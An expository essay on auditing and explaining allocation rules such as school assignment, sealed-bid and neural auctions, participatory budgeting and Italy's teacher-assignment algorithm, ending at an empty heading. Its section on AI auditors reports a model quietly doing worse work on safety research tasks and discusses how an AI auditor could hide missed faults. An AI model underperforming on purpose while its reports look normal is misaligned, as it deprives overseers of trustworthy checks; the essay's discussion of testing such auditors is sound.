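Every estimate of what a rule can achieve assumes that the operator follows it, and operators sometimes don't. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 admissions to elementary grades for the 2016–17 school year, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some of these failures may have been only paperwork mistakes, so the figure does not measure fraud. According to the findings that Grigoryan and Möller quote, many principals did not know all the rules, which were scattered across several places, while others knew the rules and broke them. Several principals rejected applicants for reasons such as concerns about attendance, and many schools gave preference to the children of employees. One principal improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew.

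The tutor who discovered Boston's exam-school error in 2020 needed much less information. Möller (2026) reports in *Transparent matching mechanisms* that the tutor noticed a mismatch between a student's grades and the official admissions score. The mistake concerned facts the student already knew, so one student's papers were enough to expose it. Professional auditors can miss such errors. A similar one occurred in Boston in 2023 despite an external audit.

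### How many people have to compare notes

Often no single participant has enough information to prove that something went wrong, but several could prove it together. Grigoryan and Möller's auditability index measures how many people that takes.

Suppose four people bid $40, $30, $20 and $10 in a sealed second-price auction. The winner should pay $30, but the seller charges $35. The winner cannot object, because as far as they know, a rival did bid $35. Even if the people who bid $30 and $20 show the winner their bids, the winner cannot rule out that the fourth person bid $35. The three losers cannot prove the overcharge without the winner, because they do not know what the winner paid. The four can prove it only by pooling what they know.

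In a first-price auction with the same bids, the winner should pay $40 and will notice at once if the seller charges anything else. If the seller gives the object to the person who bid $30, that person and the one who bid $40 can compare bids and prove that the seller broke the rules. Two people are always enough to detect a violation, however many take part.

To define the index, let θ stand for everyone's reports and φ(θ) for the outcome that the announced rule produces from them. A departure is any other outcome, ω. For given reports, the index is

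max over all ω ≠ φ(θ) of (the size of the smallest group that can detect ω).

The worst-case index is the number of people needed to expose the departure from the rules that is hardest to expose, under whichever set of reports makes that number highest. It is 2 for a first-price auction, the number of bidders for a second-price auction, and 51 for a majority vote between two options with 101 voters. If the operator of the vote announces the wrong winner, any 51 people who voted for the other option can prove it.

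The index also indicates how much privacy people would have to give up to settle a dispute. A court could resolve a complaint about a first-price auction by looking at two bids, but for a second-price auction it might need to see every bid.

The definition assumes that everyone knows who took part. If the seller can invent a fifth bidder who offered $35, even the four real bidders together cannot prove that the price was wrong.

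### Comparing lists in school assignment

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Student 1 prefers A, then B. Student 2 prefers B, then A. Student 3 prefers C. Since each student has a different favourite, both immediate and deferred acceptance give everyone their first choice. But the district, by mistake or on purpose, sends student 1 to B and student 2 to A.

Under immediate acceptance, students 1 and 2 can prove this by comparing their lists. Student 1 ranked A first and student 2 ranked it second, so A should have filled its seat before considering student 2.

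Under deferred acceptance, comparing those two lists may prove nothing. Let A's priority order be 2, 3, 1 and B's be 1, 3, 2. If student 3 had ranked A first and C second, the procedure would have run as follows:

1. A holds student 3 and rejects student 1.
2. Student 1 applies to B, which drops student 2.
3. Student 2 applies to A, which drops student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to C and stays there.

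This produces the assignment the district announced. Students 1 and 2 therefore have no proof until student 3 shows them a list with C at the top. Any other pair has the same problem, because a different list from the missing student could explain the result.

The example extends to any number of students. In a district with 5,000 applicants, showing that two students had been swapped could require all 5,000 lists. Grigoryan and Möller prove that the worst-case index is 2 for immediate acceptance and equals the number of applicants for deferred acceptance. They also find that deferred acceptance tends to have a large index for almost all combinations of lists and priorities.

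Boston's switch from immediate acceptance to deferred acceptance made it safe for students to rank schools honestly, but it also made some departures from the rules much harder to expose. Some systems are both easy for students to use and easy to audit. If students choose schools one at a time in a fixed, public order, the first student who doesn't get the school they should have had can prove it together with whoever got that school. This system again requires all schools to have the same priorities. The order must also stay fixed, because if one student's choice can change who chooses next, exposing a departure may require all but one of the participants to work together.

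A small detail of a rule can greatly change how many people it takes to show that the rule was broken. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 20 for low-income applicants. If it fills the reserved places first and then lets everyone else compete for the remaining 80, 22 applicants are always enough to expose a departure, as long as the college fills every place and meets its target. If it fills the 80 open places first, it may take 81 applicants or more. Filling the open places first admits more low-income applicants, because some win open places and leave the reserved ones to others. But the college could get the same result by reserving more places and filling those first, which would be easier to audit unless the reserve became very large.

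### What one student can notice

Most families will never compare preference lists with thousands of strangers, so Möller asks what students could notice on their own if they knew everyone's priorities and saw who went to each school, but knew no one else's preferences. Möller calls a rule transparent if, whenever the rule was not followed, at least one student would notice.

Very few rules meet this standard. Möller considers strategy-proof rules that are either stable or efficient, meaning that no student could get a better place without another getting a worse one. Such a rule is transparent if and only if it is "dictatorial", which here means students choose in turn from the remaining places.

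The swap of students 1 and 2 shows why students may not notice when deferred acceptance has not been followed. Student 1 sees that A took student 2, who has higher priority there, and has no reason to suspect anything. Student 2 likewise sees that B took student 1, who has higher priority there. Each assumes that the other wanted the place, although both would rather trade.

But Möller also proves that an operator who announces deferred acceptance can depart from it undetected only by choosing another stable assignment. If A had taken somebody with lower priority than student 1, student 1 would have noticed. When a school passes over a student for somebody with lower priority, those two people can always prove it. Proving a departure can take more people only if the departure respects everybody's priorities, so the auditability index can make deferred acceptance look worse than it is.

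Such departures can still do harm. In the example, the district could have produced the swap by secretly letting schools make the offers, as the American residency match openly let hospitals do until 1998. Two students would get their second choices instead of their first, and neither would find out.

Efficient rules offer less protection against undetected violations. Under top trading cycles, students 1 and 2 should trade, because each has the highest priority at the school the other wants. If the district skips the trade, the assignment loses the efficiency that is the rule's main purpose, and again neither student can tell. When Boston chose between the two rules in 2005, its committee objected that behind-the-scenes trading would make assignments less transparent.

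A proof of strategy-proofness would expose departures from deferred acceptance that could otherwise go undetected. The version in which students apply is the only stable rule that is also strategy-proof for them. Möller shows that if students know the district can use only strategy-proof rules, any departure from deferred acceptance will be detectable. A district could therefore use a formal or zero-knowledge proof to establish that honesty is safe under whatever rule it uses, and rely on students to notice if the results violated their priorities.

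### When the seller gains by cheating

A district that departs from its rules may have made an honest mistake, but a seller often has a motive. The economist Mohammad Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the seller can never profit from breaking the rules in a way that each bidder could attribute to other people's bids. a16z crypto's *Credible Auctions* summarises their result as a choice of any two of three properties for an auction: static (everyone bids only once and at the same time), strategy-proof and credible.

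| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result applies to auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only winners. It also assumes that the bidders' values are independent and that the seller starts with the same information about each bidder.

The ascending auction is credible even though the seller could invent a rival to keep raising the price, because doing so risks losing the sale. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the last real rival quits at $60. If the seller stops there, it gets $60. If it pretends that somebody is still bidding until the price reaches $70, there is a one-in-four chance that the remaining bidder quits first and the seller gets nothing. The seller's expected revenue falls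 to 0.75 × $70 = $52.50.

A second-price seller runs no such risk, because it has already seen the winner's bid. A seller that knew a particular bidder was rich might also profit by inventing a rival bidder in an ascending auction, but the theorem's assumptions exclude that case.

Many neural auctions collect all the bids at once, aim for strategy-proofness and set prices that depend on rivals' bids. As in a second-price auction, a winner who sees only their own bid and the bill could not detect an overcharge. A zero-knowledge proof of the outcome would solve this.

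### Publishing cutoffs

School districts have a simpler remedy. They can publish each school's cutoff, the lowest score that was enough for admission. If a school's cutoff was 72, a student who scored 70 can see why the school rejected them, and a student who scored 75 but got a school they wanted less can prove that something went wrong, without seeing anybody else's list.

An operator that publishes false cutoffs creates new evidence against itself. Suppose a school with two places admits students who scored 90 and 60, and rejects one who scored 80. If it publishes the true cutoff of 60, the rejected student will complain. If it publishes 85 instead, the student who scored 60 can see that they should not have got in. Möller proves that even if each student knows only their own list, scores and result, along with the schools' sizes and published cutoffs, somebody can always detect an unstable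 assignment.

But that person may not want to complain. The student who scored 60 has a place they want, and the relatives of the Chicago principal were unlikely to report her. Möller's analysis leaves out cases where somebody pays participants to keep quiet. To catch such favouritism, a district would need an auditor who can compare the published cutoffs with the scores of everyone admitted.

Cutoffs also cannot expose the swap of students 1 and 2. The cutoff at A would be student 2's priority score there, which is higher than student 1's. The cutoff at B would be student 1's score there, which is higher than student 2's, so both students would conclude that the district had followed the rules.

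### Applying to one school at a time

Hakimov and Raghavan, in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two doubts a student might have. The first is whether the district calculated the student's place correctly, and the second is whether it used the promised procedure at all. Publishing cutoffs can settle the first doubt. So can a staged procedure, in which students name one school at a time and learn whether it will hold them before they name the next. The district must do both to settle the second doubt.

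Suppose the three students apply in stages, and after every stage the district publishes cutoffs for each school whose seat is taken. At the first stage, each school has one applicant, so nobody should be rejected. To make the swap, the district would have to tell student 1 that A's seat is taken. Students 2 and 3 hold B and C, so the district would have to publish cutoffs for those schools too, or one of them would notice. Student 1 would then see that three seats are taken, although there are only two other students. The district also cannot swap the students at the end, because the students already know which schools were holding them.

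Hakimov and Raghavan tested their proposals in a laboratory experiment that compared several ways of running deferred acceptance. Hakimov explains that they measured whether students could use the feedback to verify their own matches, and they found strong support for both cutoffs and staged procedures. Verifying a match is a different skill from understanding why honest ranking is best, because a student who checks a cutoff only has to compare two numbers.

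The drawback of staged procedures is that families have to respond several times and may miss a deadline. A district could use them only when people seriously distrust it, and publish cutoffs otherwise.

### False information

An operator can follow its rules and still produce wrong results if its information is false. In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, university officials helped some applicants get in with fabricated athletic credentials. A student who checked a cutoff would not notice the fraud, because the fabricated record would justify the applicant's place.

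Checking every claim before assigning places is expensive, so schools might prefer to check only the claims of students who are about to get a place. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* that this can miss a false claim that changes which places other students get.

The three students can illustrate this too. Suppose A's true priority order is 2, 1, 3, and student 3 ranks A first and C second. Student 3 falsely claims to have a sibling at A and moves ahead of student 1. A therefore holds student 3 and rejects student 1, who displaces student 2 at B. Student 2 then displaces student 3 at A. Student 3 ends up at C, as they would have without the lie, but students 1 and 2 lose their first choices. When A checks the claims of the student it is about to admit, it checks only student 2, who told the truth, and so misses student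 3's lie.

Bansal and colleagues propose checking claims during the procedure, each time a school chooses among applicants. The school needs to check a claim only if that claim could lift the applicant above the cutoff, depending on how the other unchecked claims turn out. Student 3's claim meets this condition when A chooses between students 1 and 3, so A would catch the lie before it did any damage. In any one choice, if all the unchecked claims are true, the school never has to check more of them than it has seats. Bansal and colleagues also show that students gain nothing under this system by lying about their preferences or priorities.

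### Testing a rule from outside

An auditor can check whether an operator has followed a rule without understanding the rule. Anybody who has the weights of a neural auction and all the bids can run the auction again and compare the results. But the operator may also have made promises about the rule, such as that bidders always do best by bidding honestly. If nobody can read the rule, an auditor might test that promise by submitting trial bids.

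In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) work out how many trials this takes for auctions in which a single number describes what each bidder wants. Myerson proved in 1981 that suitable payments can make such an auction strategy-proof exactly when a higher bid never gets a bidder less. An auditor can therefore choose a bidder at random, fix everyone else's bids at random, and compare what the bidder gets at a lower and a higher bid. If the higher bid gets less, the auction is not strategy-proof.

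Finding every fault this way is impractical with many bidders. If 30 bidders can each make one of two bids, there are about 1.07 billion combinations, and a fault might appear in only one of them. Milionis and Pires show that the number of trials needed to find a single hidden fault grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

A more modest test is practical. Let n be the number of bidders, and let ε be the share of combinations whose outcomes would have to change to make the rule sound. To tell a sound rule from one that is at least ε away from sound takes roughly

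n / ε

trials, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly. For 30 bidders and an ε of 1 per cent, n / ε is 3,000. The test never rejects a sound rule, and it has a high probability of catching one that is at least that far from sound. Milionis and Pires extend it to payments as well.

But a rule with faults in fewer than 1 per cent of combinations may pass, and those combinations may be the ones that matter. A dishonest seller could place the faults where they affect its largest customer. The seller could also use a sound rule for the trial bids and a different one for the real sale, unless it had committed to a single rule beforehand.

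### Looking inside a neural auction

An auditor with access to a network's weights can also look for patterns in how it calculates. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, the most detailed attempt so far, examines a trained network that sells five items to two bidders.

For each pair of a bidder and an item, the network produces 64 internal numbers. These are hard to interpret because each may reflect several things at once. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the same information with 512 features, of which at most 32 are active for any pair. When they ran the auction on numbers reconstructed from these features, the winners and payments hardly changed, so the features had kept nearly everything the auction used.

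A language model then looked at examples of when each feature was active and wrote a short explanation of the feature. According to its explanation, one feature was active in auctions that earned the seller a lot of money. To test the explanations, the researchers had the same model use them in a separate session to predict whether each feature would be active in auctions it had not seen. The feature being tested was active in about half of the test cases.

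When the model predicted that a feature was active, it was right 63% of the time (a precision of 0.63), and it identified 67% of the active cases (a recall of 0.67). Random guessing scored about 0.5 on both measures. If a feature was active in 100 auctions and inactive in another 100, the model would typically identify 67 of the active cases and wrongly flag about 40 of the inactive ones.

Some explanations were much better than others. The one about high revenue caught 15 of 25 active cases with no false alarms. Another, which linked a feature to bidders who gained little from the auction, caught only 9 of 25 and raised 17 false alarms.

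To test whether the features affected results, the researchers also reran the auctions with each feature switched off, halved, unchanged and doubled. For 165 of the 512 features, an outcome such as revenue moved steadily in the direction they had predicted. Strengthening 26 of those features significantly increased what bidders could gain by lying, and strengthening 17 reduced it.

The researchers could check one smaller network against a known answer, because Myerson's theory gives the most profitable auction for a single item. One of the network's features distinguished well between cases where the seller should keep the item and cases where it should sell. Doubling this feature brought the network's results slightly closer to Myerson's auction, and switching it off moved them further away. This is good evidence that some features correspond to real economic distinctions.

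### What an auditor could certify

An auditor could use these methods to certify that changing a particular feature raises revenue on average in the auctions tested, which could help an engineer find out why a network keeps items it should sell. But the auditor could not certify that the 512 explanations together describe the rule accurately, because many of them predict poorly and 347 of the features had no steady effect on the outcomes tested.

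An auditor could also prove that the auction is not strategy-proof by finding a false bid that leaves a bidder better off than the honest one. Anybody with the weights could confirm it by running the auction once with each bid. But even if a search finds no such bid, one may exist. The researchers started each search from 20 different bids and improved each of them 200 times, which could still miss the most profitable false bid. The regret they measured is therefore only a lower bound on the true regret.

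For the same reason, this kind of audit cannot replace formal verification. A company that wants to promise bidders that honesty is always safe would do better to use a network such as GemNet, whose menus are designed to ensure this, than to train an unrestricted network and inspect it afterwards. Inspection is most useful for auctions already in use, or for questions the designers did not think to ask.

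### AI systems as auditors

The language model that explained the neural auction was acting as an auditor, and AI systems could do much more of this work. They could recalculate every school admission in a city each year, or search continuously for profitable false bids. This would help small districts and bidders who cannot afford experts.

But people would then need a reason to trust the auditor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. An AI auditor that did the same could miss faults while its reports looked normal. If the same model also helped design the rule, it might overlook its own mistakes.

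People need to trust an AI auditor more when it reports no faults than when it reports one. If it reports a fault, it can supply evidence that others can check without trusting the system, such as two students whose records conflict or a false bid that profits the bidder. A report of no faults could mean either that there are none or that the system did not search thoroughly enough.

Before relying on such reports, a regulator could plant known faults in copies of real records and count how many the system finds. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the system should not be able to tell which records are tests. Otherwise its score could be a poor measure of how carefully it checks other records. The regulator could also have several systems from different companies examine the same records independently.

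## Does understanding a rule make people accept it?

An audit can show that an operator followed its rule, but people who lost out may still refuse to accept the outcome. Experiments on whether explaining the rule wins people over have produced mixed results, partly because accepting a rule can mean several things.

Trust in the operator, a sense of fairness, acceptance of a bad result and willingness to take part do not always go together, so an explanation that improves one may do nothing for the others. A parent whose child missed a place at a popular school may trust the school district to run an honest process and still think it unfair to favour siblings. Another parent may think the rule is fair but appeal anyway, because the child matters more to them than the rule does. A third may distrust the district but apply again next year because there is no other way to get a place.

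### Explaining a disappointing grade

One experiment grew out of a dispute in a large university class. Some students noticed that their teaching assistant graded more harshly than the other assistants. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw both the original and corrected grades.

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* recreated the situation in 2016 with 103 people on an online course. They graded their own essays and one another's, and software adjusted the grades for harsh or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned people to see only their final grade, the final grade and a short account of the adjustment, or the final grade, the account and the raw grades. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. "Disappointed" people had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they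 received.

| Information | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When people saw only their grade, those who were disappointed by it trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the procedure removed that difference, but adding the raw grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the bad grade.

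Only 30 to 39 people saw each version. The trust score averaged answers about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in the other students, so it doesn't separate understanding the procedure from trusting it. The explanation of the procedure also included a reason to think it fair, namely that it corrected for harsh graders. Kizilcec notes that an explanation without such a reason might not have worked.

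### Dividing snacks

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied people who could see how everyone else had fared. They had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted each one. An algorithm then looked for the division with the largest product of everyone's totals, where a person's total was the points they had given to the items they would receive.

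Suppose two people each divide 100 points between a chocolate bar and a bag of crisps. The first puts 90 on the chocolate and 10 on the crisps, and the second puts 60 and 40. If the first person gets the chocolate and the second gets the crisps, the product of their points is 90 × 40 = 3,600. If they swap, it is 10 × 60 = 600. The algorithm therefore gives the chocolate to the first person, who ends up with 90 points, and the crisps to the second, who ends up with 40.

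People rated the fairness of the result on a scale from 1 to 7 when they first saw it, again after getting an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points, and a third time after they had discussed the division and had a chance to change it.

| What people rated | At first | After explanation | After chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, people who first thought it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
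| Own share, everyone else | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's result, people who first thought it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, everyone else | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

The explanation lowered the ratings of satisfied people and raised those of dissatisfied ones. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. The 71 people's average rating of their own share fell from 5.4 to 5.2 after the explanation, then rose to 6.0 after they had the chance to change the result.

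But interviews suggest that many people changed their minds for good reasons. One participant had felt sorry for somebody who received unappealing items, until the table showed how much that person wanted them. Others had got their first choice and assumed everybody else had too. They rated the result as less fair when they saw that some people had received far fewer points.

Only five of the 23 groups changed the division. Trying alternatives convinced many people that nothing better was available. The discussion also let people give reasons they could not express through points, such as wanting a snack for a flight. Every group followed the same steps in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having power over the result from the effect of discussing it.

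The explanation also made some people less willing to criticise the algorithm. Twelve participants concluded that a bad result was the fault of whoever had assigned the points. In one group, a member wanted to give an item to another member who valued it more, and the other member agreed. A third pointed out that this would greatly reduce the giver's score, and the group kept the division as it was.

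### Explaining government decisions

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) presented people with one of two scenarios, a denied visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm increased trust more than making it accessible did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

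Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm also mattered. A government therefore cannot rely on the original study to justify explaining its algorithms while keeping them secret.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased trust in automated recommendations from the police, in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. The second of their two experiments, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told citizens how to get the outcome they wanted. Every kind of explanation raised trust, and people also acted more trustingly. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to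 explain, whatever the explanation contains.

These results are more favourable to explanation than those from the online course and the snack experiment. One possible reason is that people who read about an imaginary visa refusal lose nothing themselves, whereas the students had received real grades and the snack groups could compare their shares with other people's.

### Voting on a city budget

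In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how their city should spend part of its money. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which computer scientists call the greedy rule. The method of equal shares is fairer to minorities but harder to understand. It divides the money equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it.

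Suppose 100 voters have $100,000 to spend. The 60 voters in the north all support two northern projects that cost $50,000 each, and the 40 in the south all support a southern project that costs $40,000. The greedy rule funds both northern projects and leaves the south with nothing. Under equal shares, each voter has $1,000. The northerners pay about $833 each for one project and cannot afford the other, while the southerners spend all their money on theirs. This leaves $10,000 unspent, so the city needs another rule for leftover money.

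*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared the two approaches on 35 votes from 2019 to 2022. It found that equal shares distributed satisfaction more evenly but lowered the average, and it described the method as harder to explain.

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to judge the results of both rules for an imaginary budget. Before anybody explained the rules, 87 per cent thought equal shares had produced the fairer result. The students were judging the list of winning projects, much as the players in the Democratic AI experiment voted for a rule that nobody had described to them.

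The researchers then gave each student one of three explanations: how the rules worked, how well the results matched individual voters' choices, or how each rule had divided the money between districts and types of project. The table shows average fairness ratings before and after the explanation, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules work | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
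| What individual voters got | Slightly negative → slightly positive | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| What districts and project types got | About 0 → −0.31 | 0.64 → 0.97 |

Among students who learned how the rules worked, 87 per cent said they understood the greedy rule well, but only 49 per cent said the same about equal shares. They still rated equal shares as fairer and more trustworthy. Understanding the greedy rule did little to convince students that it was fair, and they thought it less fair after seeing how it divided the money.

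All the participants were students, and no real money was at stake. But the city of Aarau in Switzerland used the early results when it designed a real vote in 2023. It explained equal shares on its website before the vote and published the split between districts afterwards. Equal shares funded 17 projects with 50,000 francs, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. About 1,800 of the city's 22,000 residents voted, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the rule or its explanation affected turnout.

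People may also come to accept a new rule by using it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that after voting, 26 per cent more citizens preferred the new methods and 44 per cent more found them fairer. The report attributes the shift to values such as altruism and willingness to compromise. However, the new methods also funded almost 24 per cent more projects for the same money, so some people may have just liked the results.

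People will also use quite complicated rules when they have a say in the decision. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a rule under which residents spend one budget as individuals and another as members of groups that assess particular fields. In 2025, 38 residents used it to divide 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 projects.

A more demanding ballot need not put voters off either. The students in Zurich tried six kinds of ballot and clearly preferred ranking five projects, which they rated among the easiest to use and the best at capturing their preferences. This is encouraging for ranked-choice elections, but the students did not have to follow or accept a ranked-choice count, in which officials typically eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer those votes to the voters' next choices.

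### Why New Orleans changed its school assignment rule

In 2012 New Orleans began assigning school places by top trading cycles, a rule that lets students trade their priorities. Officials wanted "as many students as possible to get into their top choice school". They replaced the rule with deferred acceptance after a year. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020) write in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching* that one of the most important reasons was that it was difficult to explain how the old rule handled priorities. Alvin Roth, a co-author, advised the organisation that helped design the city's system.

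An example shows what officials would have had to explain. School A has two seats and school B has one. Ana has the highest priority at A but prefers B, and Ben has the highest priority at B but prefers A. Cleo also wants B, where her priority is lower than Ben's but higher than Ana's. Under top trading cycles, Ana and Ben trade priorities, so Ana gets the seat at B and Cleo has to go to A. Cleo's parents would learn that B had taken a student with lower priority than their daughter, because of a trade that did not involve her.

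Under deferred acceptance, Cleo gets the seat at B. Officials can tell Ana's parents that B took a student with higher priority. The parents can understand that reason and, if the district publishes cutoffs, check it.

The city gave up little for this. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran both rules on real applications from 2011–12. On average, 772 of 1,196 applicants got their first choice under top trading cycles and 762 under deferred acceptance. But top trading cycles left 158 students in Cleo's position, while deferred acceptance left none.

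The new rule did not end families' distrust. Education Next's *The New Orleans OneApp* draws on interviews with 21 parents and a survey of 504 in 2014, after the change. Families could rank eight schools, and listing more could only help them, but applicants for the main entry grades listed 3.1 on average. Many of the parents interviewed believed that if they listed only their favourites, the district would have to give them one. Among families who listed fewer than eight schools, 315 got no place in the main round, and about half of them later applied to a school they had left out.

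Many complaints were about the schools themselves. One parent said the system would be great "if we had better choices". Only 22 of the 90 schools in the 2015–16 system had an A or B grade from the state. Parents were still complaining in 2019 about missing their first choice, and supporters of the city's charter schools still blamed the shortage of good schools, according to The Lens' *Class Dismissed* (2019).

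There was also evidence of unfairness that rejection letters would not have revealed. Valant and Walker (2023) found that, among families with the same first choice for kindergarten, Black applicants were 9 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get it, and children in poverty were 6 points less likely than other children. In later grades, where the rules favoured students whose schools were closing, Black and low-income applicants were more likely than others to get their first choice. The district could truthfully tell each rejected kindergarten family that another applicant had higher priority or a better lottery number. Families might accept that explanation and still have good reason to object to the priorities.

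### Boston's school start times

In December 2017, Boston announced new start times for its schools, based on an algorithm developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The district wanted teenagers to start later and buses to cost less, but many younger children would have had to start much earlier. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan within weeks.

The families objected mainly to the results. They knew the new school times, and they worried about lost sleep and afternoon childcare. A clearer account of the algorithm could have helped them argue about its goals, such as how much inconvenience to accept for cheaper buses, but it would not have made the new times easier to live with.

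### When trust is deserved

Trust is deserved when a rule and its operator are as good as people believe. A useful explanation would therefore raise trust in good rules and lower it in bad ones. An experiment that measures only whether trust goes up cannot distinguish a useful explanation from effective advertising, which can raise trust in bad rules too.

An explanation may reassure people even if they don't read it. *Unintended Effects of Algorithmic Transparency* reports that believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, and lead them to rely on it without good reason. An operator could exploit this by offering a link to an explanation that hardly anyone opens. If Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues are right that people respond to the effort of explaining, an explanation with little content might also reassure them.

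Losing trust can also be a mistake. Kizilcec cites earlier research which found that adjusting grades for bias and reliability made them 30 per cent more accurate. The disappointed students who lost trust when they saw the raw grades may have been distrusting a procedure that was better than a simple average.

What people learn from an explanation affects their trust more than whether they like their result, especially if it corrects a false belief about how others fared. In the online course, explanation helped only people who were disappointed with their result. An explanation can also lower trust. The figures for each district made the greedy rule look worse and equal shares look better, and the table of points led some people in the snack experiment to notice inequalities they had missed. In those cases people had reason to think less of the result, so an operator should not count their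 loss of trust as a failure of the explanation.

Before approving an explanation, a regulator could test whether it helps people judge the rule. It could show some people a sound rule and others a version with a serious fault, such as a hidden advantage for richer families, and have the operator explain both in the same style. If people trusted the two rules equally, the explanation would be reassuring them without helping them judge.

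## Can people contest a decision made by a rule they cannot follow?

A family that understands and trusts the district's explanation may still think the result is wrong, and then it needs a way to challenge the decision. Courts and legislatures have given people rights against decisions made by computers, but most of the leading cases concern programs that people wrote. If an AI found the rule, the family, its lawyer and the judge may all be unable to read it.

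### What a challenge requires

To win a challenge, a family has to know the rule and the facts the operator used, and show an error in either. Someone with the power to correct the error also has to hear the case.

Suppose a school gives priority to children who live within a kilometre, and the district rejects a girl who lives 800 metres away. If the district publishes the priorities and tells her parents which address it used, they may notice that the address is out of date. They could also argue that the priority itself is unlawful. The table shows what changes if a trained neural network ranks the applicants instead.

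| What the family needs | Written priorities | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The district publishes it | The district can publish the weights, but nobody can read them |
| The facts | The district lists them | The district lists them |
| Proof of a wrong fact | The family's own papers | The family's own papers |
| Proof of an unlawful rule | A comparison with the law | Tests on many imaginary applicants |
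| Someone to correct the error | An official who can apply the rule again | An official who can run the network again but cannot judge its results |

A wrong address is no harder to prove than before, and the district can rerun the network with the right one to see whether the result changes. Showing that the rule itself is unlawful is much harder, because a lawyer can compare written priorities with a statute clause by clause but would need access to the network and an expert to test it. The official hearing the case also has trouble telling whether a surprising result is a mistake or what the designers wanted.

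### When one correction changes other people's results

A tax office can correct one person's bill without changing anybody else's. School place assignments are harder to correct because places are limited.

In the earlier example with three schools, deferred acceptance sends student 2 to B and student 3 to C, because student 2 has higher priority at B. Suppose the district has the wrong address for student 2 and so ranks student 3 higher. Student 3 then gets B and student 2 goes to C. If student 2's parents prove the mistake a month into the school year, the district can remove student 3 from B, though student 3 did nothing wrong, admit student 2 to B as an extra pupil, or leave both students where they are and compensate student 2.

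In a large district, one correction can displace a chain of students. Under deferred acceptance, officials can at least tell each of them who took their place and why. If a neural network assigns places using everybody's data at once, correcting one address could change results across the city, and nobody could tell the students who lost their places why. Districts therefore have good reason to keep a few seats free for successful appeals instead of moving other students.

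### The Italian teachers

In 2015 Italy hired teachers under a special national plan and used an algorithm to assign them to posts. The algorithm sent some upper secondary teachers to lower secondary schools in provinces far from home, in subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, teachers who ranked below them got the posts they wanted near their homes. The higher-ranked teachers went to court, complaining that the ministry had given no reasons and that no official had considered their cases.

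They lost at first, but the Consiglio di Stato (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for them in judgment no. 2270. The judges thought officials should generally automate large, routine procedures that involve no discretion, because automation saves time and rules out carelessness and favouritism. But they held that an algorithm is an administrative rule like any other, and that citizens must be able to find out who wrote it, how it was developed, what it prioritises and which data it uses. The ministry must also explain the formula as a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand.

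The court held that it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and that this was reason enough to invalidate the procedure, so the teachers did not have to find the faulty line of code. The results also seemed to break the statute, which required the ministry to go through the provinces in each teacher's order of preference. The judgment protects people's ability to trace an outcome to the rules and to contest it.

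The teachers had received a remedy by then. In August 2017 the court had ordered the ministry to look beyond the computer's results and offer them suitable local posts that were still vacant. The ministry did so. Because these posts were vacant, the court did not have to take posts away from the lower-ranked teachers.

The judgment is harder to apply to a rule that AI has designed. The judges assumed that a rule is "built by man and not by the machine" and that the machine only applies it. They also held that officials must exercise discretion themselves when they develop the tool, rather than leave it to the software. A ministry that used AI to search for an assignment rule could argue that its officials had exercised discretion by choosing the goal and the conditions. The court mentioned deep learning only briefly, saying that officials especially need to keep testing and updating tools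 that use it.

Later disputes over the same hiring plan led to another ruling, *Sentenza 8472/2019*. According to AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*, the ruling's principles include a right not to face a significant decision based only on an automated process, and a duty to correct data errors and prevent discrimination.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

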